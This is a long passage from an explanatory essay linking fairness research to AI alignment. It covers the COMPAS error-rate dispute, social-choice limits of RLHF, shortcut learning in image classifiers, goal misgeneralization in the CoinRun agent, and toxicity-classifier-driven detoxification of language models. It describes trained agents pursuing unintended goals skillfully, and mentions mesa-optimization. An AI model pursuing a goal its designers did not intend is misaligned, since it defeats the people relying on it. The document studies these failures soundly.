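ProPublica's presentation of its figures made this mistake easy. A table in *Machine Bias* gave 44.9% for African American defendants beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". Many readers would take this to mean that 44.9% of the Black defendants labeled higher risk didn't reoffend. The correct figure is 37%, compared with 41% for White defendants, so this reading reverses the direction of the gap. Angwin and colleagues also called the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people it flagged reoffended. But only 45% of all defendants in the data reoffended,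 so flagging people by coin flip would have been right about 45% of the time.

In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters denied neglecting base rates. They had run a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, gender and whether the person reoffended, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is only a partial answer, because calibrated scores will usually differ between groups even among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's other argument was weaker. It used likelihood ratios to argue that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but in its own counts, 59% of White defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio (the rate at which a test flags reoffenders, divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else)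 must be combined with the base rate to give a defendant's chance of reoffending.

So the critics were right that the gap in error rates doesn't establish a defect in the algorithm. But the gap still matters to the people it disadvantages. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum zero, ProPublica's error rates would mean that Black defendants who never reoffend get about two and a half months more, on average, than White defendants who never reoffend.

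The data had problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. In the statistics Chouldechova cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates is an artifact of policing. Rearrest would then be a flawed proxy for reoffending, much as cost was for medical need, and a tool could be perfectly calibrated to arrests without anyone noticing the flaw.

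### Conflicting values in alignment

Some alignment researchers have used similar proofs to argue that no single objective could capture what people want. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly as follows. Let A be a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living.

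1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a great many people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse than A.
2. Make everyone equal at 2. If there are enough newcomers, this is at least as good, since it removes inequality and most people gain.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

So the huge population at 3 must be better than A. But many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If A is that very happy population, the four principles contradict one another, and any objective that ranks every outcome must violate at least one of them.

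Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help, because the same conflicts will turn up in people's answers. Eckersley instead proposes making AI systems uncertain about their objectives. A system can spread its confidence over several complete rankings, but each ranking violates at least one of the four principles. The four probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 25% or more. If the system leaves some comparisons undecided instead, it has to leave at least two. Eckersley also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, while uncertain agents will do so only in response to a broad threat.

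### Combining many people's preferences into one reward

Other researchers apply social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training with a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how developers fit a reward r so that people prefer answer y to answer z with a probability of about σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ converts any number into a probability. Each answer gets one reward, no matter how much people disagree about it.

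Siththaranjan and colleagues earlier proved that this method effectively ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. Three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward favors red even though a majority likes blue best. Favoring red isn't obviously wrong, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, but a developer who uses the standard method has chosen this way of ranking answers, perhaps without realizing it.

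Sometimes no reward can match the majority's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a matching reward would have to score A higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies such cycles and proposes training toward a game-theoretic equilibrium instead of a reward. Citing that work, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that under general preferences a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of judgments grows.

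Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws the broadest conclusion, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone. One of the paper's arguments uses Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule never produces cycles, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to how people rank a third, then one person must dictate the result.

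The theorem is sound, but it leaves developers more options than this conclusion suggests. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that relaxing the condition about third options allows many voting methods, including Borda count. Mishra also invokes Sen's theorem, under which a group choice that respects unanimous preferences can't guarantee more than one person the final say over private matters, such as a user's wish not to encounter certain racial stereotypes. Mishra proposes building models for narrower groups of users.

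*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward can't align a model with people's preferences when those are sufficiently diverse. It warns that training may follow the majority's preferences and ignore a minority's completely. This is the result closest to the harms that fairness researchers study.

### Applying the four checks

The fairness conflict in COMPAS is general, because Chouldechova's equation holds for any yes-or-no test and any two populations, such as mammograms at two clinics with different rates of cancer. But the equation applies equally to human judgment, so it isn't evidence of a problem specific to AI.

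ProPublica's finding led directly to the fairness proofs, which came before the papers by Eckersley and Mishra. But those papers rely on much older theorems, which Arrow published in 1950, Sen in 1970 and Arrhenius in 2000.

Setting aside the problem with arrest data, a perfect predictor of rearrest would have no false positives in either group. The gap in error rates therefore comes from imperfect prediction combined with unequal base rates, which is closer to a lack of ability than to a wrong target or a wrong lesson. Greater accuracy would eventually remove this conflict, but not the conflicts between voters who disagree about colors or between the four principles about populations, which remain even when everyone knows all the facts. The proofs show that designers have to choose between goals, which is a reason to ask who makes the choice. None of them describes a system that competently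 pursues a goal nobody intended.

Alignment papers made little use of the fairness proofs. Eckersley cites both, but only in one sentence, which says that fairness research "is already producing its own impossibility results". The paper also lists criminal risk scores among the systems that make ethical trade-offs. Mishra cites neither proof. A more recent paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), makes more direct use of fairness research, though of a different kind. To remove gender stereotypes from a model's representations of words, researchers had to decide that linking "receptionist" with "female" was a stereotype but linking "queen" with "female" was not. Großmann treats this choice as a small instance of the general difficulty of deciding what an AI system should be aligned with.

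## Controlled experiments on shortcut features

Stereotypes like the link between "receptionist" and "female" also turn up in software that labels photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured how such links change when a model learns from them. In the training photographs of people cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. In new photographs from the same collection, the trained model identified only 16% of the cooks as men.

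An exaggeration like this might come from the system learning the wrong lesson, but it is hard to tell from the output alone. Researchers have therefore built datasets and video games around a known shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but that the designers don't want the system to use. They can then watch what the system does when the shortcut stops working.

### Amplified gender associations

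Zhao and colleagues used two collections of photographs. One, imSitu, labels each picture with an activity and the people and objects involved in it. The other, MS-COCO, lists the objects in view. For each activity, they computed the share of women among the people doing it:

b(activity, woman) = c(activity, woman) / [c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)]

"Men Also Like Shopping" (Zhao et al., 2017) compared the gender balance of activities in the training labels of imSitu, a set of labeled photographs, with the balance in a model's predictions. Women were the people cooking in 66% of cooking photographs according to the training labels, and in 84% according to the predictions. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training labels and 12% in the predictions. On average, the predictions moved 5 percentage points further toward whichever gender the training data already favored, and 7.2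 points further for the most lopsided activities. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Ordinary guessing can produce this effect. Suppose 100 photographs show 66 women and 34 men cooking, and half the photographs of each sex are too blurry to tell which it is. A model that labels every blurry photograph "woman" labels 83 photographs "woman" in total and is right 83 times. If it instead gives that label to a random two-thirds of the blurry photographs, the total is about 66, but the model is right only about 78 times. Training for accuracy therefore rewards the exaggeration. The real model probably had to guess often, since it scored only 24% on the standard measure for imSitu.

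A model that could correctly identify every cook's gender would not amplify the bias in its training data. The amplification probably comes from the model's limited ability, combined with a training target that ignores who bears the errors, much as in the COMPAS dispute. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the new photographs resembled the training ones, so there was no distribution shift. This makes the result a poor example of goal misgeneralization, even though the model learned a stereotype.

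Their remedy adjusted the trained model's predictions without retraining it. It penalized labels that pushed an activity's gender ratio more than 0.05 away from the training ratio, predicted again, and repeated this up to 100 times. Amplification fell by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on MS-COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjusted predictions still reproduced any imbalance already in the datasets.

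### Blond men and waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a shortcut in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a model that never calls a man blond but is otherwise correct would misclassify every blond man while getting only 0.85% of the training images wrong.

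They also made a dataset, Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, with only 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images. In a third dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" were a misleading clue.

Standard training minimizes the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into groups, such as blond men and dark-haired women, and minimized the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

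minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Suppose 990 of 1,000 pictures belong to a common group and 10 to a rare one. Model A misclassifies 10 common pictures and 9 rare ones, for 19 errors. Model B misclassifies 50 common pictures and 1 rare one, for 51 errors. If the loss is the error rate, standard training favors A, while worst-group training favors B because its highest group error rate is 10%, compared with 90% for A.

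During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that their pictures have more influence on the next adjustment. Someone has to label the groups in the training data, but the finished model works without those labels.

At first this made no difference on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either objective. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training picture, including those of blond men, and failed only on blond men they had not seen before. Even the worst group's training loss was therefore close to zero, which left little for the new objective to improve.

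Worst-group training began to work when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights or by ending training early. The table gives each tuned method's test accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in parentheses. The middle column shows results for a simpler remedy that samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling of groups | Worst-group training |
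|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The training data were the same in every column. They evidently contained enough information to recognize most blond men, but standard training did not use it well.

There is other evidence that the networks did not simply lack the ability. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early on Waterbirds, the network correctly classified only 6.7% of the images in the group where it did worst, compared with about half for random guessing. To score that far below chance, the network must have been following a rule that reliably gave the wrong answer for that group.

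Later researchers found that a network can still encode the right features when its answers rely on a shortcut. They retrained only the network's last layer on a balanced set of pictures, which is close to the "little tuning" that Shah and colleagues use to define a capability. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) combines this technique with computer-generated pictures of underrepresented kinds. It reaches 89.5% accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds and 85.7% in CelebA without anyone labeling the groups.

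Larger networks don't reliably solve the problem. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that bigger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, but that size made no significant difference on CelebA. Larger networks never did worse in their experiments, but they did with several of the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested.

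### What makes a correlation spurious

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, points out that the image background would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify birds by habitat. "Spurious," like "misaligned," is therefore defined relative to what the designers want.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from collecting data badly. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that link would exist only in the dataset. Better sampling can remove that link, but even a perfectly representative sample would still link waterbirds with water. Likewise, an accurate sample of an unequal society would contain gender stereotypes.

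The labels in these datasets mark which birds are waterbirds but not which features make them waterbirds. According to the survey, models tend to learn the shortcut if it is simpler or less noisy than the relevant features. A large network can then memorize the exceptions and score about as well on the training data as a network that learned the intended rule.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied the strength of a shortcut that involved no social group. They put colored borders around small pictures of objects from ten classes and tested the trained network on pictures without borders. When the border matched the class half the time in training, the network classified about 78% of the test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% when the border matched 95% of the time, and to 10%, which is chance, when it always matched. A network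 that needed only the border to classify its training pictures may not have learned to recognize the objects at all, so the last result could reflect a lack of ability as well as reliance on the border.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it for an experiment they had first circulated in 2021:

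1. They generated 100,000 training levels and always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct.
2. They trained the agent until it reached the coin reliably. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had the same result in every training level.
3. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided obstacles skillfully and ran to the end, and it generally ignored the coin.
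4. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. The agent scored almost the same as with a visible one, which suggests it had been picking up coins only by accident.

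Even in this simple game, identifying what the agent had learned took further work, because it might have been heading for the wall and not just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward, and the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong lessons from the same correct reward.

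In a second game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning method.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues studied a similar confusion of means and ends, but with a learned reward that was wrong, whereas the reward in this game was correct.

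### Whether a classifier has a goal

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". Three of their four examples are the face, husky and skin-lesion classifiers. The fourth is a chest X-ray classifier that was more likely to predict pneumonia if the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues interpret its goal as identifying the hospital. They do not discuss CelebA, Waterbirds or the study by Zhao and colleagues.

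Shah and colleagues define goals loosely enough that a classifier can have one, but it is harder to identify that goal. For their main examples, they require the model to do almost perfectly on some nontrivial task in the new setting. The husky classifier seems to meet this condition, since it answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" otherwise.

The CelebA network probably does not show goal misgeneralization. Its most obvious possible goal is to call women blond and men dark-haired, but a network doing that would get every dark-haired woman wrong, and this one was right about at least 41% of every group. It seems to have combined hair and gender. Almost any error would count as goal misgeneralization if we treated giving the most likely answer based on a mixture of features as a goal.

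Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares how probable an agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that responds to what it sees in a fixed way. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first assumption, so that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the test gave a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 6.7% for a path that wandered at random.

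This test needs a sequence of actions, but a classifier gives only one answer per picture. Langosco and colleagues say it is difficult to separate failures of goal from failures of ability in supervised learning (training on labeled examples). They describe shortcuts in classifiers as a similar problem, while Shah and colleagues treat them as cases of the same problem.

The training data for both the waterbird classifier and the CoinRun agent fit more than one rule, and both learned an unintended rule that failed when the situation changed. This failure is worrying in an agent because an agent can pursue the wrong goal persistently and skillfully, getting into ever worse situations. The classifier doesn't pursue goals this way, so the harm it causes depends on what people do with its answers.

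### One method for both problems

If the two failures have the same cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. More varied data helps with both, but it helps with so many other problems that this is weak evidence of a shared cause. A more specific remedy is to train a system to learn several rules that fit the training data equally well, then find out which one people intended.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, applied this idea to classifiers. They changed Waterbirds and CelebA so that the shortcut gave the right label for every training picture. A model could then make no training errors while relying on the background or on gender. Their method trains one model with several outputs. It uses new, unlabeled pictures, on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, to make the outputs give different predictions. A little more information is then enough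 to choose among the outputs.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, took a similar approach to the coin problem. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places and received no reward there. Their algorithm, ACE, compared what the agent saw with its training experience and proposed two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture representing each reward and chose the coin. The agent then trained further on its own estimate of that reward.

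| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The first row serves as a baseline, since any agent that moves right will run into some coins. The ordinary agent scored less than four percentage points above it, and the final ACE agent scored about 16 points above it. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which their agent turned back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

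The result supports a shared cause, because a way of separating shortcuts from intended rules helped in a game as well as in image classification. But ACE is proprietary, so it is hard to know how closely it resembles the method for classifiers, and this experiment tested it only on CoinRun. The agent also still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the phrase "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" in the paper's title overstates the result.

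Worst-group training has a counterpart in games too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimize its largest regret, the gap between the reward it received in a level and the reward it could have received. Designers don't have to know the wrong goal in advance, but they need training levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior and the reward is reliable. The paper notes that research on spurious correlations makes a similar assumption. It also warns that real rewards may be wrong in just these unusual cases, which would give the agent a bad target to learn from.

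### An attempt at a common measure

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, tries to put unfairness, shortcuts and distribution shift into one theory. Mehta defines the bias of a model as

B = I(Ŷ; A | Y)

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the right answer and A is an attribute such as gender or background. B measures how much A tells you about the prediction once you know the right answer. If B is zero, people or pictures with the same right answer get the same predictions, on average, whatever their attribute. Mehta argues that if two problems have similar values of B, the model's accuracy on the worst group should also be similar, given some technical assumptions.

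One prediction is that a spurious correlation of strength α does as much damage as a group imbalance of about (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 90% of the waterbirds but only 10% of the landbirds appear over water. Then α is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the formula gives 9 to 1. But the birds over water already include nine waterbirds for every landbird. In this simple case, at least, the formula describes the same dataset in two ways and doesn't show that two different problems are equivalent.

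The experiments are not convincing either. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracy differed by 3.7 percentage points between CelebA and a dataset for predicting people's income. The paper's own table lists 47.2% and 71.2% for standard training, a difference of 24 points. No other method in the table shows a difference of exactly 3.7 points.

Even with better data, B could not identify a cause, because it is above zero whenever error rates differ between groups with the same right answer. It is above zero for a network that relies on gender and for a toxicity classifier that reacts to words for social groups. It is also above zero for COMPAS, whose unequal error rates can arise without a shortcut, and for a system whose only problem is that it has seen too few examples of one group. B may be useful for finding out who is worse off, but developers who want to fix the problem also need to know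 why.

### Gender Shades and lack of ability

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited commercial software that classifies faces as male or female and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rates fell after the vendors acted on the results.

Sagawa and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* to support the claim that models can learn spurious associations with gender and ethnicity. Such associations could explain the software's errors on darker-skinned women, but a more obvious explanation is that it was trained on too few images of them. That would be a lack of ability, though the harm to the people it misclassified would be just as real.

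The later improvement doesn't show whether the software had lacked practice or learned a shortcut, because more varied training data addresses both problems. To show that it had learned a shortcut, someone would have to identify the shortcut. For example, if the software relied on hair length, editing only the hair in a photograph should change its answer. Retraining just the last layer could then show whether the rest of the network already encoded the information needed to answer correctly. Outside auditors who can only submit photographs can run the first test but not the second.

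### Which came first

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and colleagues, made this kind of failure a research topic in alignment. Langosco and colleagues credit it and a post by one of its coauthors as perhaps the first work to explicitly separate failures of goal from failures of ability. It appeared in June 2019, about two years after the study by Zhao and colleagues and a year after *Gender Shades*, but five months before Sagawa and colleagues published their experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds.

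The fairness findings that most clearly came first are therefore the ones whose mechanism fits worst or is still unknown. The CelebA finding fits better but came later. Informal discussion among alignment researchers also goes back further, to at least 2016. Writers compared the problem to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced people who care about food and love.

Hubinger and colleagues concentrated on a special case called mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the one its designers chose. The classifiers here give no evidence of such a search, and neither does the CoinRun agent, as Langosco and colleagues say themselves. The husky classifier (2016) and the chest X-ray study (2018) did demonstrate the broader failure, and both came before CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues nevertheless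 describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. That is fair if the term is limited to agents trained by reward, but not if it includes classifiers, as Shah and colleagues propose.

The later alignment papers took more from research on shortcuts than from research on fairness. Langosco and colleagues cite work on spurious correlations, but not Zhao and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues or *Gender Shades*. Shah and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* only when warning that predicting criminality from faces can spread harmful stereotypes. They make more use of a 2018 paper by Hendricks and colleagues on gender bias in image captions, citing it in their suggested remedies as an example of work that could help developers select models that give good answers for good reasons.

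Some researchers worked on both AI safety and shortcut features. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the experimental study by Pan and colleagues on flawed rewards, as well as the study by Pham and colleagues on network size and the worst group.

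## Experiments that optimize text against a toxicity score

Toxicity classifiers score text for likely abuse. Websites use them to moderate comments, and around 2020 researchers also began using them to steer language models away from abusive text. Like the classifiers for birds and faces, toxicity classifiers relied on shortcuts, so the steering experiments show what can happen when someone optimizes a language model against a flawed proxy learned from human judgments.

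### How classifiers came to penalize identity and dialect

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labeled toxic or non-toxic by human raters. Early versions of the classifier gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

The raters weren't obviously at fault. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so by these rounded figures somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, presumably because many people used it as an insult. A classifier that treats the word itself as evidence of toxicity will classify such comments fairly accurately.

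To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages to the training data that used the overrepresented identity words harmlessly. They tested the retrained classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by an identity word. A measure of how much the false positive rate varied between identity words fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72. The retrained classifier still ranked a toxic comment from the original source above a non-toxic one about 96% of the time. The imbalance in the data was therefore a cause of the problem, though most of the variation remained after retraining.

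In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. Tweets that looked more like African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them, were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect more typical of White users.

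These figures alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, because Sap and colleagues had to assume that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other. Their better evidence is an experiment in which new crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether they could offend anyone. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when workers had no extra information, and 0.44 when the instructions either mentioned the dialect or asked workers to consider the author's likely race. About 75% of the workers were White, and some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but their ratings of the same tweets still depended on what they were told about the dialect or the author's race.

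The identity-word problem is mostly a failure to learn the Wikipedia raters' judgments, since a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would not have flagged "I am a gay man" as toxic. The dialect problem comes largely from the judgments themselves. When raters misread a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels will penalize that dialect even if it learns to match them perfectly.

### From measurement to target

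In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave researchers a standard way to measure toxic output from language models. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had a model continue each one 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings. The best steering method they tried reduced this to 17%.

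The researchers warned that classifiers like Perspective overrate the toxicity of identity words and African American English. They compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments and found a correlation of 0.83 on web documents but only 0.65 on text from GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, so machine-written text was already a distribution shift.

### Four detoxification methods on GPT-2

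Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested what else changes when a model becomes less toxic. They applied four methods to GPT-2, all of which relied on the same collection of online comments labeled for toxicity:

- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic text only.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activity, then uses it to adjust that activity while the model writes.
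- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that the classifier scores as least toxic.

The main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens)]

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity on that text is 20. Detoxification should raise perplexity on abusive text and leave it about the same on other text.

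Detoxification raised GPT-2's perplexity on toxic tweets, but PPLM also raised it by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To test the effect of dialect, Xu and colleagues compared non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English with their equivalents in African American English, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the results. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. This ratio rose to almost 400 as the strength of GeDi increased.

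Perplexity is a harsh test of GeDi. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 when comparing methods. They also ran a test that didn't rely on perplexity, asking crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations of 100 half-tweets with those from ordinary GPT-2. The workers found all four methods less toxic than the original but all except DAPT less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for openings in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often with those openings as with White-aligned ones.

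Xu and colleagues attribute this side effect to the data faults that Dixon and Sap had identified. The explanation is plausible, since four different methods had the same side effect and GeDi's got worse with more steering. But they did not retrain on corrected labels, which would have tested it directly. The methods were also trained on comments but tested on tweets, so some of the damage probably came from that shift. They also cite a deployed product, Microsoft's Zo, a detoxified chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

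### DeepMind's lower scores

In the same year, a DeepMind team pushed the automatic score much lower with a model of 1.4 billion parameters (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, keeping only 22% of the documents at the strictest threshold. They also filtered the model's output with a separate classifier, choosing from up to four continuations, and tried PPLM. The table gives the share of openings for which Perspective rated at least one of a system's 25 continuations as toxic.

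| System | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with PPLM (best earlier method) | 49% | 17% |
| DeepMind's model, unchanged | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% |
| The same, plus filtering of output | 8% | 1% |

Compared with the best earlier result, toxicity fell sixfold on toxic openings and 17-fold on non-toxic ones.

Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per system, and average human-rated toxicity fell along with the automatic score. In a smaller test that used tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter lowered the average human rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for continuations of African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for continuations of White-aligned English. The continuations of African American English still scored as more toxic on the automatic measure (22% against 14%), but the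 human ratings did not show this difference.

After strong detoxification, the annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90. Another advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon and scored 0.95. Among outputs that Perspective flagged as toxic, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% with the unchanged model to 30.2% with the strictest training filter, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

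After detoxification, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if the models have not learned to exploit it. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 800 toxic texts and 90 harmless ones. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic texts, it flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones. Most flags are now wrong because so few toxic texts remain. A developer who keeps lowering the score from that point will mostly be removing harmless text, such as beer reviews and mentions of gay people. The same base-rate effect appeared in the COMPAS dispute.

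### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured side effects with the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The strictest filter on the training data left the model only about as good at predicting ordinary web text as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Annotators noticed little difference in grammar, clarity or consistency, so the damage was less visible than in the experiments on GPT-2.

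Filtering also raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The unchanged model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised it more for sentences about women. Among texts about the four ethnic groups tested, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. African American English started with a higher loss than White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

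The low thresholds were partly responsible. Welbl and colleagues removed documents with scores as low as 0.05, though they consider thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. Jigsaw had worked on reducing Perspective's bias mainly at high scores, so the filter relied on scores in the range where Perspective was least dependable.

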